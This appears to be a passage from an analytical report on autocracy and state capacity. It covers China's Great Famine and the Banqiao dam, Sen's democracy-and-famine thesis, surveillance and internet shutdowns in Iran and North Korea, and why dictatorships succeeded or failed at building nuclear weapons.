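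Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32–43% of the famine deaths, though they treat the figure as illustrative. They think the same thing may have happened in the Soviet famine of 1932–33, when death rates were also higher in productive regions such as Ukraine.

Fan and colleagues object that the quotas were not always so rigid. After floods in 1954, Beijing cut the amount it took from Hubei province from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and sent grain in. From 1954 to 1962, provinces whose harvests fell also gave up less grain, except in 1959 and 1960. Fan and colleagues conclude that quotas stayed high in those two years because the centre did not know that harvests had failed. The two explanations fit together reasonably well. An official who might be blamed for a bad harvest can hide it, as he could not hide a flood on the Yangtze, and people then go hungry because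 the fixed quota takes grain they need.

The government eventually corrected the error. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and began importing food. The state's share of the harvest fell from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965, and China has had no famine since. The procurement system otherwise changed little and the Communist Party stayed in power, so fixing the policy did not require democracy, but the fix came only after millions of people had died.

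### Why some places suffered more than others

The famine's severity varied enormously within China. *Political elites and hometown favoritism in famine-stricken China* (Kung and Zhou, 2020) cites county death rates in Sichuan that ranged from 8 to 109 per thousand. Every county had the same ruler and type of regime, so something else must explain the differences.

One well-known explanation is the ambition of provincial leaders. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who ranked lower and had more to gain from promotion. They reported that provinces led by alternate members took more excess grain and had about 1.11 more deaths per thousand people, and that political rank alone explained 16.83% of the excess death rate.

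That result is no longer safe to rely on. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warned that the article might contain errors that made its core findings unreliable, including incorrectly compiled or calculated indicators. The original data are unavailable. The notice refers readers to two 2014 discussions of the errors, a critique by Yang, Xu and Tao and a reanalysis by Kung himself.

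Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. Such leaders should be otherwise similar, so a difference in how much grain they took should reflect their status. He found a gap in grain taken that was three times as large as the gap between all full and all alternate members. But China had fewer than thirty provinces, so very few leaders can have been close to the line. Stommes, Aronow and Sävje (2021), in *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design*, warn that this method has serious statistical problems when data are limited. Their warning is about political science in general, but it seems especially relevant here. Career incentives may well have mattered, but these two studies are weak evidence of how much.

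Other research points to pressure from the central government, which in 1958 set counties different grain yield targets by location, all of them unrealistically high. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2022) compared counties across the boundaries between target zones. A target one standard deviation higher led to 18 more deaths per thousand people in 1960, a far larger effect than Kung and Chen reported for rank.

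Fewer people died in places the state had trouble reaching. The economist Elizabeth Gooch, writing in History Today, estimates that rugged terrain saved more than 4.6 million lives, since poor roads made it harder to carry grain away and to bully local officials. Ties to senior Party leaders also protected some places. Kung and Zhou found that each additional Central Committee member who came from a prefecture, an area made up of several counties, meant about 46,500 fewer deaths there. County data from Henan suggest that the state took as much grain from well-connected counties as from others but returned more of it as relief.

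These differences are evidence that regime type doesn't decide everything, because targets, quotas and relief rules changed how many people died under a single dictatorship. They are much weaker evidence that an autocracy can reliably protect people, since mountains and natives of an area in influential posts are not checks on power, and peasants could not choose to have either. Comparisons within China also all fall under the same national system, so they can't show whether a democracy would have prevented the famine.

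### The Banqiao dam

In August 1975, a year before Mao died, a typhoon dropped more than a metre of rain on parts of Henan in three days. The Banqiao dam, which dated from the early 1950s, collapsed on 8 August, and about sixty other dams in the area failed too. The official count is about 26,000 deaths. Higher estimates, which include people who later died of hunger and disease, reach 170,000 or more.

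Some of the causes went back to the Great Leap, when officials built reservoirs quickly and cared more about storing water than about releasing floods safely. The hydrologist Chen Xing objected at the time and lost his post. China had capable engineers and had tested an atomic bomb in 1964, but officials could overrule the engineers without answering to anyone outside the party.

National leaders learned of the dam collapse quickly, as they had not with the famine. They sent help, and the water ministry had other dams checked and strengthened. But the government kept the disaster from the public and did not declassify the death toll until 2005. A state can therefore keep its leaders informed and still leave citizens unable to judge whether the dam above their town is safe.

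### Would elections and a free press have prevented the famine?

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a reasonably free press has ever had a major famine. He argued that reporters alert the government to hunger early, and that opposition parties and voters give leaders a motive to act by punishing those who ignore it. Sen mainly compared China with India, which suffered a terrible famine in Bengal in 1943 under British rule but nothing on that scale after independence in 1947, although it remained very poor.

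China in 1959 fits both parts of the argument. No newspaper could print the real harvest figures, and officials had much more to fear from their superiors than from the farmers whose grain they took. The argument also applies to a leader who knows people are starving and does not care, a problem that better statistics would not solve.

Critics of Sen's claim have offered counterexamples, including hunger deaths in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, in Malawi in 2002 and in Niger in 2005, all under elected governments. Sen's defenders can rightly reply that far fewer people died than in China. They can also reply that these democracies were not functioning properly, but this is risky, because if a famine proves that a democracy was not functioning, no evidence could count against the claim.

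The effects of democracy are also hard to separate from other things that prevent famine. Rich countries rarely have famines whatever their government, and most autocracies avoid them most of the time, as China has since 1961. Britain's elections did not protect Bengal, because the starving people there could not vote in them. Preventing famine seems to depend on whether the people at risk can put pressure on those in charge.

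Sen himself stressed another limit. India had a higher death rate than China in ordinary years, and he and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that the difference amounted to more deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had caused. Mass starvation makes headlines and can bring down a government, but a child's death after years of poor food and no medical care usually does neither.

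## How do Iran and North Korea use digital technology and AI?

Iran and North Korea are the only regimes on the sceptics' list that have lasted into the age of AI. Neither is a leader in AI, and both are under heavy sanctions. They do much of their digital repression with fairly simple tools. Iran lets most people use the internet but cuts them off in a crisis, whereas North Korea has never let ordinary people onto the global internet.

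### Cameras, phones and number plates in Iran

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022 the morality police arrested a young woman, Mahsa Amini, under that rule. She died in custody, and protests spread across the country. Street patrols had become politically risky, so officials shifted much of the enforcement to cameras, phones and databases.

Investigators know most about a phone app called Nazer. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) describes how it works, based on a copy of the app that the investigators obtained. Police officers and vetted volunteers who see an unveiled woman in a car enter the place, the time and the number plate. The system flags the car to the police and sends its registered owner a text message warning that the police will impound the car if the owner ignores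 it. Since September 2024, users have also been able to report unveiled women in taxis, ambulances and public transport. None of this needs AI, because people spot the women and the system can find a car's owner by looking up the number plate in a vehicle database.

In the city of Isfahan, officials went further. Filterwatch (2025), which monitors Iran's internet, interviewed nearly twenty people who had received threatening messages or had evidence of how the scheme worked. It found that the authorities combined surveillance cameras, contactless card readers and IMSI catchers, which are fake phone masts that make nearby phones reveal their identity. They then got the names from phone companies and government databases. Iran International thought this method was limited to Isfahan, but UN investigators later obtained copies of police warnings to women in Tehran and Gilan whom strangers had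 photographed.

There is much less evidence that facial recognition does this work, though officials have often said it will. Holistic Resilience's *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of “Surveillance and Interception” on Citizens* (2025) concluded that full facial recognition in public places was not yet technically feasible. The software could not reliably detect whether a woman was veiled or identify people at protests. Many projects were still collecting images and locations without being able to analyse them properly. The UN investigators were told that a Tehran university had installed facial recognition at its entrance in 2024. This is plausible because the technology is easier to use at a gate, where people pass one at a time, and the university already has their photographs.

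Official numbers deserve similar caution. The UN report on Iran, *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026), quotes an Isfahan official who reported more than 97,500 public warnings over the 2025 new year holiday, and a Tehran official who planned to activate 80,000 trained volunteers. Such officials gain from looking busy, much as Chinese officials gained from reporting record harvests in 1958.

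The punishments are better documented. A human rights group counted at least 618 arrests of women in 2024 under one police campaign, and Iranian media reported that the authorities closed more than 50 businesses in the summer of 2025 for serving unveiled women. Surveillance has made it riskier to defy the hijab rules, but many women still go out without one. The government suspended a harsher dress law in December 2024 and had still not put it into force in early 2026.

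Iranian authorities also use phones to punish critics. After Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, they deactivated the SIM cards of several journalists and activists who had criticised the government online, which cut them off from banking and other services. No judge had ordered this, and the victims had no way to appeal. To get their numbers back, some had to delete posts or publish texts that officials had written for them.

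### How to disconnect 90 million people

Iran's internet providers reach the rest of the world mainly through one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. This gives the government a single place to cut the connection.

Networks abroad keep lists of routes, which tell them where to send data for each address. During the 2019 protests, Iran partly withdrew its addresses from those lists, a change outsiders could easily see. It now uses a less visible method. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, compared the lists with attempts to reach machines inside the country and found that during the 2022 and 2026 shutdowns, 80–88% of Iran's address blocks stayed listed while the country's gateway discarded the traffic. The number of Iranian machines visible from abroad fell from about 935,000 before the January shutdown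 to around 10,000 at the lowest point of the second one.

*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes how the earlier shutdowns differed. The table combines that history with later measurements.

| Shutdown | Length | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About 6 days | Cut mobile and fixed lines, partly by withdrawing routes |
| September 2022 | About 2 weeks | Cut mobile internet at night, for roughly 100 hours in total |
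| June 2025 | About 2 weeks | Filtered traffic at the gateway, which reduced it by about 90% |
| January 2026 | 17 to 20 days | Cut nearly all foreign traffic and, at first, domestic services and landlines |
| February to May 2026 | Almost 3 months | Cut foreign traffic to about 1% of normal and left a slow domestic network |

Iran can sustain long internet shutdowns more easily because it has spent years building a National Information Network, which can keep government offices and other important services running when the country is cut off from the global internet. In January the authorities initially disabled this network too. During the longer shutdown, the network gave people a few basic services and access to state-controlled news and messaging, according to SBS (2026). The foreign minister was still able to give a live interview to an American television network over Zoom during that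 time.

Access began to return on 26 May. Cloudflare (2026), an American company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, measured Iran's peak traffic that day at 40% of the year's highest level, with 91.6% of web requests coming from Tehran. Connections were still poor in July. Filterwatch (2026) described dropped connections, slow pages and rising prices for VPNs, tools that hide a user's traffic from the censor. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026) recorded the year's largest decline in internet freedom in Iran, which joined China and Myanmar at the bottom of its rankings.

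### The January killings and the war

Protests over the economy began on 28 December 2025 and soon reached all 31 of Iran's provinces. *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), by the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, describes the crackdown that followed. On the evening of 8 January, the government shut down the internet, mobile phones and landlines. Deaths rose sharply soon afterwards, as millions of people went into the streets. Witnesses in and around Tehran saw security forces fire on crowds with rifles, shotguns and heavy machine guns. On 9 January, the National Security Council reportedly told the security forces to crack down "without any restraint".

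A state foundation said 3,117 people died, including members of the security forces and 690 people it called rioters. A human rights organisation that the investigators considered credible estimated over 7,000 deaths, including up to 6,500 protesters. It also estimated that the authorities had arrested more than 50,000 people by mid-February. The investigators have not settled on a death toll, partly because Iran has never let them into the country.

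The shutdown probably made the killing easier to hide and harder to escape, though the timing alone can't prove that it caused more deaths, since the crowds were also larger that night. Videos of families searching among body bags at a morgue south of Tehran still appeared online on 11 January. Parliament had already tried to block one way around such shutdowns in October 2025, when it made possessing an unlicensed satellite terminal, such as Starlink, a crime. A user whom a court considers an "enemy agent" can face execution.

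When the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, the Iranian government cut the internet again. The shutdown kept civilians from learning where the strikes were and which roads out were safe. A state at war does have reason to fear cyberattacks, and Iran had used that justification in June 2025.

### North Korea controls the device itself

Most North Koreans can use only a domestic network, so the government does not have to disconnect them in a crisis. Foreign films, songs and news, which smugglers bring in on memory cards, are harder to control, so the government has built censorship into phones, tablets and computers.

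The German security researchers Florian Grunow and Niklaus Schiess analyzed North Korea's Red Star operating system and a tablet called Woolim, and presented their findings in 2015 and 2016. The tablet opened only files that the government had digitally signed or that the tablet itself had created, so a film copied from a friend's device would not play. It also took screenshots as people used it, which the owner could see but not delete. Red Star added a hidden mark to media files that identified the computer. Each new computer could add its own mark, so an official who seized a copy might trace the people who had passed it on.

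A newer North Korean phone that the BBC examined in 2025 took a screenshot every five minutes and stored it in a folder the user could not open. When someone typed the usual word for South Korea, the phone changed it to "puppet state". A few escapees have described how they got around these controls, but the penalties are severe. A 2020 law allows the death penalty for distributing foreign media, and the UN human rights office reported in 2025 that the state had executed people for it.

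Like Nazer, this system depends very little on AI, and people still have to inspect the phones. If a government could afford to have software read every screenshot, it would no longer need to choose whose phones to inspect.

### Stolen cryptocurrency and borrowed identities

Abroad, North Korea uses computers mainly to get money, some of which pays for its nuclear weapons and missiles. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, attributed to North Korean hackers $2.02 billion of the about $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen worldwide in 2025. It estimated that they had stolen at least $6.75 billion in total by the end of that year.

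About three quarters of the 2025 sum came from one theft. In February, hackers took roughly $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea within days. The hackers had first broken into the company whose software Bybit used to approve transfers. They then made a fraudulent transfer look ordinary on the screens of Bybit's staff, who approved it. Deceiving the few people whose approval was needed was much easier than breaking the cryptography.

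North Korea also places programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. A UN panel estimated in 2024 that they earned roughly $250 million to $600 million a year. Accomplices abroad often receive the company laptops and keep them running, so that the workers seem to be where they claim to live. An American court sentenced one accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. Her operation had helped workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million.

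AI has made this fraud easier. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass technical interviews and then do the job. Some seemed unable to write code or hold a professional conversation in English without it. The need for years of training used to limit how many such workers the state could send out. These workers got around that limit by using a commercial product from the United States, which bans nearly all trade with North Korea.

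### What is known of North Korea's own AI

North Korean scientists publish some AI research. Hyuk Kim, writing for the analysis site 38 North in 2024, found papers on monitoring mask-wearing during the pandemic, on reactor safety and on a war game in which software learned tactics by trial and error. These papers show that the country has people who understand the methods, but not that the army uses the results.

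Claims about North Korea's military AI come mostly from state media. In March 2025 they reported that Kim Jong Un had watched a test of attack drones equipped with AI, and in September he called developing AI for drones a top priority. Photographs showed drones hitting targets, but a drone can do that with a human pilot or by flying to fixed coordinates, so the photographs are little evidence of whether the drones used AI or what it did.

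### How the two states do on the four tests

Both governments clearly fail the test of benign use. They watch and punish their own people, and North Korea steals from foreigners as well.

Neither Iran nor North Korea has a meaningful record on AI accidents, because neither is known to run systems powerful enough to cause a large one, and both would probably conceal one. But Iran's internet shutdowns did a lot of unintended damage. Some companies lost up to 90% of their revenue, according to a UN expert's findings reported in The Jerusalem Post. The Washington Examiner's *Iran's internet is back, until it isn't*, a strongly anti-government article, put the direct cost of the long shutdown at about $3.3 billion.

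Iran has corrected some errors, though only those that hurt the state. In September 2026 its first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said that filtering the internet had weakened Iran's own security, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*. So many people had turned to VPNs that officials could see less of what was happening online, and he said Iran had felt the consequences in its recent wars. Mao's officials were afraid to deliver this kind of bad news, but Aref delivered it in public. There has been no such reckoning over the January killings. North Korea has no free press or opposition that could expose a mistake, and outsiders rarely learn whether its leaders have noticed one.

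Competence varies a great deal within each state. Iran can cut off almost all of the country's internet traffic in little more than two hours, but it can't reliably identify a protester in a crowd. North Korea is desperately poor, yet its hackers are among the best thieves in the world. One likely reason for their success is that they can't fake their results. A frightened official can make up harvest figures, but the government can see whether stolen money has arrived.

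### What weak access to AI does and does not prevent

Sanctions and scarce equipment have limited both states, but not very selectively. Iran depends on cameras imported from China, and that trade has continued even though the American government blacklisted Tiandy, one of the suppliers. Since 2017, UN sanctions have banned the sale of almost all machinery and electronics to North Korea, which must make it very hard to assemble the thousands of advanced chips needed to train a leading AI model. Poverty and isolation would have made that difficult anyway, so it is hard to tell how much difference the sanctions make. The sanctions do little to stop someone from using a false name to open an account with an American AI company, which only the company's own checks can prevent.

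Weak access to AI did not prevent the January killings, because the security forces, like the Nazi squads in eastern Europe, needed only guns. The government could impose the internet shutdown that helped conceal the killings simply by controlling a gateway.

An autocracy that leads in AI would probably behave differently from Iran or North Korea. Iran cuts off nearly everyone's internet access partly because it can't identify dangerous messages quickly enough. A government with enough computing power could read every message and block only the dangerous ones, without losing billions of dollars or depriving its own police of information. Its repression might then look milder from outside, with fewer shutdowns and perhaps fewer deaths, while leaving people much less room to organise. It would also need a working economy and many skilled researchers, whom it might take more care not to frighten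 away. And it would run AI systems that could cause serious accidents, which neither Iran nor North Korea has yet had to prevent.

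## Why have some dictatorships built nuclear weapons and others failed?

Nuclear weapons projects offer some of the clearest evidence of how institutions affect what an autocracy can do, because many autocracies have attempted the same task and it is fairly easy to tell whether each one succeeded. The hardest part is usually making the explosive material. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs, so engineers have to either enrich the uranium, which means raising that share, or make plutonium in a reactor. Either method takes thousands of people years of work with machinery that the ruler probably does not understand.

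### Why later projects did worse

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts seventeen states whose leaders clearly committed themselves to building a bomb. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later projects succeeded (South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), and they took about seventeen years. The projects in Iraq, Libya, Syria, Yugoslavia, Brazil and South Korea failed, and Hymans left Iran's result open.

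Later projects fared worse even though they could use published science and buy equipment on the black market. Money does not explain the pattern, since the states that failed had, on average, higher incomes per person when they started than the states that succeeded.

Hymans thinks the main cause was management. He argues that scientists and engineers build bombs efficiently when leaders give them enough resources, let them control their own work and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Leaders tend to do this in what he calls legal-rational states, where officials follow rules and a politician who overrides the experts faces consequences. In neo-patrimonial states, rulers govern through personal favour, and officials expect them to interfere. If such a ruler badly wants a bomb, he may interfere even more, which can slow the project down. Most states fall between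 the two types.

This theory does not depend on whether a state is a democracy. The first four nuclear powers were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, and Hymans argues that scientists had enough control over technical decisions in all four.

Hymans's statistical evidence is weaker than his case studies. He first reported a correlation of 0.77 between an index of government capacity and how efficiently each project ran. He corrected this to −0.57 in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), where three reviewers discussed his book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*. The corrected figure is presumably negative because abler governments took fewer years. A correlation of that size would account for about a third of the variation between projects. Hymans called the index very crude. India and Yugoslavia score about the same on it, yet he treats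 India as a rule-bound state and Yugoslavia as neo-patrimonial.

### Mao's China and Saddam's Iraq

China tested its first bomb in 1964, nine years after the project began and three years ahead of schedule, despite the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project. Nie chose people for their expertise rather than their political reliability, which was unusual in Mao's China, and protected them from interference. He liked to say that as a manager he was a servant of the experts. A party faction around President Liu Shaoqi, which favoured orderly administration and could sometimes restrain Mao, also gave him some help.

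The project may have finished just before the Cultural Revolution would have derailed it. Mao launched this campaign against supposed enemies within the party and the professions in 1966, and some of the top nuclear scientists ended up on pig farms. Hymans argues that with a merely competent manager, China would probably not have had a bomb by the time Mao died. That seems a little too strong, because China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, a year into the Cultural Revolution. But the campaign badly delayed other projects, including nuclear submarines.

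Saddam Hussein's project began in earnest after Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in June 1981. Over the next decade Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. In 1987 Saddam gave control to his son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. According to *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), a review of Hymans's book, Kamel abruptly switched enrichment methods, bought equipment on the black market and frightened the scientists with impossible deadlines.

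One of the reviewers, Gaurav Kampani, found that the contrast between a ruler who let experts work and one who did not didn't fit the evidence very well. Saddam mostly left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani blames their chief, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who insisted on an unproven piece of equipment and kept the teams from sharing information. Iraq also had too few technicians and too little industry. In Kampani's view, Mao interfered more in his bomb project than Saddam did. Iraq also built ballistic missiles and chemical weapons under Saddam.

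Hymans replied that institutions only create tendencies, which an exceptional manager like Nie can overcome. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. A historian who looks for orderly institutions only after a project has succeeded will probably find some.

### Rulers who could not check the work

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016) uses archives and fieldwork to explain what went wrong in Iraq and Libya. She found that both rulers meddled less than Hymans's theory would suggest and usually left scientists to run the programmes. The bigger problem was that neither ruler could find out how the work was going.

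In 1985 Iraq's leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody wanted to tell him. When they could no longer hide the delays, they blamed another agency. Kamel ran that agency, and he took over the project as a result. He threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but never did so. Kamel also misled Saddam, falsely reporting in the autumn of 1990 that Iraq was on the verge of having a bomb.

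Saddam knew that his scientists were not telling him everything. But he had split his government into competing agencies so that none could threaten him, and none could audit the nuclear project. Mao's officials hid bad harvests out of terror. Iraq's scientists also had reason to be afraid, but they hid their failures partly because they could get away with it.

Libya's nuclear program had worse problems. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most of the country's state institutions in the 1970s, and Libya trained too few scientists to be able to fire the bad ones. Braut-Hegghammer writes in Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) that some staff stayed away because of the commute, and others had taken second jobs because the pay was so low. Egyptian scientists working there effectively went on strike in 1977 and seem to have won better conditions. The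 Libyans left some expensive equipment in its packaging because they feared the unstable electricity supply would break it. They worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s and got no results.

A ruler who cannot judge technical work may also believe a fraud. Juan Perón, who led Argentina after the Second World War, fell out with the country's scientists and instead trusted Ronald Richter, an Austrian who falsely claimed to have nuclear secrets.

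These cases suggest that leaving experts alone is not enough. Kampani points out that politicians can inspire or bribe scientists but usually can't tell good work from bad, so they need other experts to review it. Secrecy makes this difficult because it keeps out most of the people who could do the review. A secret government AI project would have the same problem, in a democracy as well as a dictatorship.

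Researchers disagree about how close Iraq came to building nuclear weapons. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the programme was starting to make progress under Kamel and would most likely have produced weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. Hymans thinks the programme was a failure and nowhere near a breakthrough. He also thinks American officials misread it, and that their fear of missing a second secret programme helped lead to the invasion of 2003. A badly run project can be dangerous even when it produces nothing, because foreign governments may not be able to tell that it is failing.

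### Germany's failure and the Soviet success

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and by the following autumn the army had a uranium project. The project never produced a working reactor or a bomb. Hymans does not include it among his seventeen projects, presumably because Hitler's government never fully committed to building a bomb. Leaving it out helps make the early projects look so successful.

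Political meddling only partly explains Germany's failure. Some German physicists had denounced relativity as "Jewish", and in 1937 an SS newspaper attacked Werner Heisenberg, later the project's best-known scientist, for teaching it. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, stopped the attacks on him the next year. In early 1942 the army concluded that a bomb probably could not affect the war and handed most of the research to a civilian council. This was a sensible decision for a country that was already short of materials and would soon be under heavy bombing. Even the American project, which employed more than 100,000 people at its height, finished only after Germany had surrendered.

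The Nazi regime had done more damage to the project in 1933, when it drove out Jewish scientists, some of whom later worked on the bomb for Germany's enemies. Hans Bethe, who lost his university post that year, later led the theoretical work at the American bomb laboratory. In Britain in 1940, two other refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a bomb might need only kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tons.

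The Soviet Union started later and tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Stalin made it an urgent priority and put Beria, his police chief, in charge. The first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design passed on by spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a communist who had also fled Nazi Germany. Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. It also let Beria check what his scientists told him against the work of people who had already succeeded, which Saddam never had a way to do.

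Beria knew little physics and terrified his staff, but he mostly left technical decisions to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, and gave him whatever he needed. Prisoners mined uranium and built much of the plutonium plant at Mayak. The physicists escaped the kind of campaign that had destroyed Soviet genetics. According to a well-known but second-hand story, Kurchatov warned Beria that the bomb depended on quantum physics and relativity, and Stalin said to leave the physicists alone because the state could always shoot them later.

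The physicists therefore had limited autonomy. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the Soviet Union's best physicists, complained to Stalin that Beria did not understand the work. He left the project and then lost his institute, though he stayed out of prison. Stalin had banned genetics a year before the first bomb test, but he spared physics. One likely reason is that everyone would know if a bomb failed to explode, whereas Lysenko could blame a bad harvest on his enemies.

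Scholars disagree about how to classify Stalin's state. In a review, Matthew Fuhrmann called it neo-patrimonial and pointed out that it ran the second most efficient nuclear project in history. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, treat Stalin as a personalist ruler but do not consider his state neo-patrimonial, because it had a highly developed bureaucracy. Their distinction seems right, and it means one man can dominate a state without making it incompetent.

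### Bombing, sanctions and foreign help

Fuhrmann also thought Hymans dismissed rival explanations too quickly. The six failures support this criticism, because outside pressure or a change of aims seems to explain about half of them.

| Failed project | Probable main reasons |
|---|---|
| Iraq | Poor management and weak industry, then the 1991 Gulf War and inspections |
| Libya | Too few scientists and broken institutions, then a deal with the United States and Britain in 2003 |
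| Yugoslavia | Poor organisation and the loss of scientists to other countries |
| South Korea | American pressure in the 1970s |
| Brazil | Better relations with Argentina and the return of civilian rule |
| Syria | Israel's bombing of a reactor in 2007 |

Bombing has had mixed results. It ended Syria's project, at least for now. In Iraq, the 1981 attack made Saddam more determined, and Hymans thinks the reactor had not been a real threat. The 1991 war was more effective because inspectors went in afterwards and dismantled what they found.

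Hymans thinks treaties and export controls explain only a small part of the slowdown. It was already under way in the 1970s and 1980s, when these controls were so weak that inspectors and Western intelligence agencies missed Iraq's entire secret programme. In a 2012 interview in The Diplomat, he accepted that controls had made more difference since then. They still have limits, since North Korea built nuclear weapons despite them.

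The effect of foreign help is more disputed. Hymans argues that it greatly benefits well-run projects but does much less for badly run ones, and can even harm them. His example of harm is Yugoslavia, whose scientists made contacts abroad through Western programmes for peaceful nuclear research. Some emigrated, and others feared that joining a weapons project would ruin their reputations. Fuhrmann replied that few other countries seem to have had this experience, and that India clearly gained from foreign help. The equipment that Libya never unpacked fits Hymans's milder claim that badly run projects waste help.

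### North Korea and Iran

North Korea is the hardest case to explain if personalist rule prevents success. Hymans said in 2012 that after at least 30 years, and more likely 50, the country had shown only the bare ability to set off a nuclear explosion. It has since carried out four more tests, and the last, in 2017, was far more powerful than the others.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that North Korea may have about 60 assembled warheads and material for at least 30 more, according to the German broadcaster DW. *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (Yonhap, 2026) reports that President Trump put the number at 57 in August 2026, and that South Korea's defence minister answered with 80 to 120. The minister later said his figure came from a private institute. In November, North Korea's ruler, Kim Jong Un, inspected warhead designs and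 promised to build more weapons, according to state media quoted in *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone* (Zwirko, 2026).

North Korea's slow start fits Hymans's theory, but it later made more progress than he expected. Persistence probably explains much of that progress. Saddam and Gaddafi kept putting wars and domestic troubles ahead of the bomb, whereas three generations of the Kim family pursued it, even while people starved in the 1990s. Way and Weeks cite an estimate that the programme cost $700 million a year, nearly 2% of the economy. Kim Jong Un has also publicly honoured his weapons scientists and given many of them new flats, so he may be treating them somewhat as Nie treated his.

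Iran had no known nuclear weapon as of early December 2026. Its long delay is poor evidence of bad management, because its leaders may have chosen to stay just short of a bomb and because foreign agents sabotaged its equipment and killed some of its scientists. Way and Weeks do not classify Iran as personalist, and Braut-Hegghammer called it a strong state that was much more likely to succeed than a country like Saudi Arabia.

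The bombing campaign of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, except for one at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the attack. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 they still did not know exactly where the plant was, and that Iran had not let them return to any of the bombed sites. The agency's last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Some of it is close to weapons grade. The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but outsiders now know much less about what it has.

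Iran's intentions are also uncertain. In September, a senior security official said that the country still followed its late leader Ali Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons, but that he did not know what would happen in future (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in a November interview that the policy had not changed and that Russia and China opposed changing it (Naharnet, *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine*, 2026). By 5 December he was hinting at a possible shift (Ghanem, *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine*, 2026).

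### Better administration can make a dictatorship more dangerous

Nie Rongzhen was an excellent manager, and his work gave nuclear weapons to Mao, whose policies had just caused the worst famine in history. Honest reports and promotion on merit would also have helped Saddam build a bomb, without making his aims any safer. Nie's scientists could tell Mao how to build a bomb, but nobody could restrict how he used it. An autocracy that protected its AI researchers as well as Nie protected his physicists would probably get better AI systems and use them for whatever its ruler wanted.

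Hymans also thinks Western governments worry too much about developing countries and too little about advanced countries, including the United States, which have the greatest capacity to do harm.

Personalist dictators are among the worst at building nuclear weapons, but they also seem to want them most. Way and Weeks found that between 1946 and 2009, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4% to 7% of their years in power, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.1% to 2.7% for all other regimes. Earlier studies had found almost no effect of regime type because they grouped all autocracies together when comparing them with democracies.

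Part of that gap could arise because badly run projects drag on for decades. Way and Weeks therefore also measured how likely each kind of regime was to start a project. In their basic model, the chance of a start in any given year was about two and a half times as high under personalist rule. This result is less certain because it rests on only 15 to 17 starts. The figures come from a draft, but the published article (Way and Weeks 2014) makes the same argument.

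They suggest two reasons for the pattern. A strong army can protect a ruler from invasion but may also overthrow him, while nuclear scientists have no troops to overthrow him with. A personalist ruler also has few colleagues who could object to the expense or to foreign sanctions. Weeks told the alumni magazine On Wisconsin that regimes that fight many wars often also try to get nuclear weapons.

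It is much harder to establish whether such rulers show less restraint once they have the bomb. Braut-Hegghammer cites research suggesting that they can become more dangerous, but very few of them have had nuclear weapons. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, within a year of his first test. Mao's troops ambushed Soviet soldiers on a disputed island in 1969, and North Korea shelled a South Korean island in 2010. All three leaders had taken large risks before they had nuclear weapons, so the bomb may not have changed their behaviour much.

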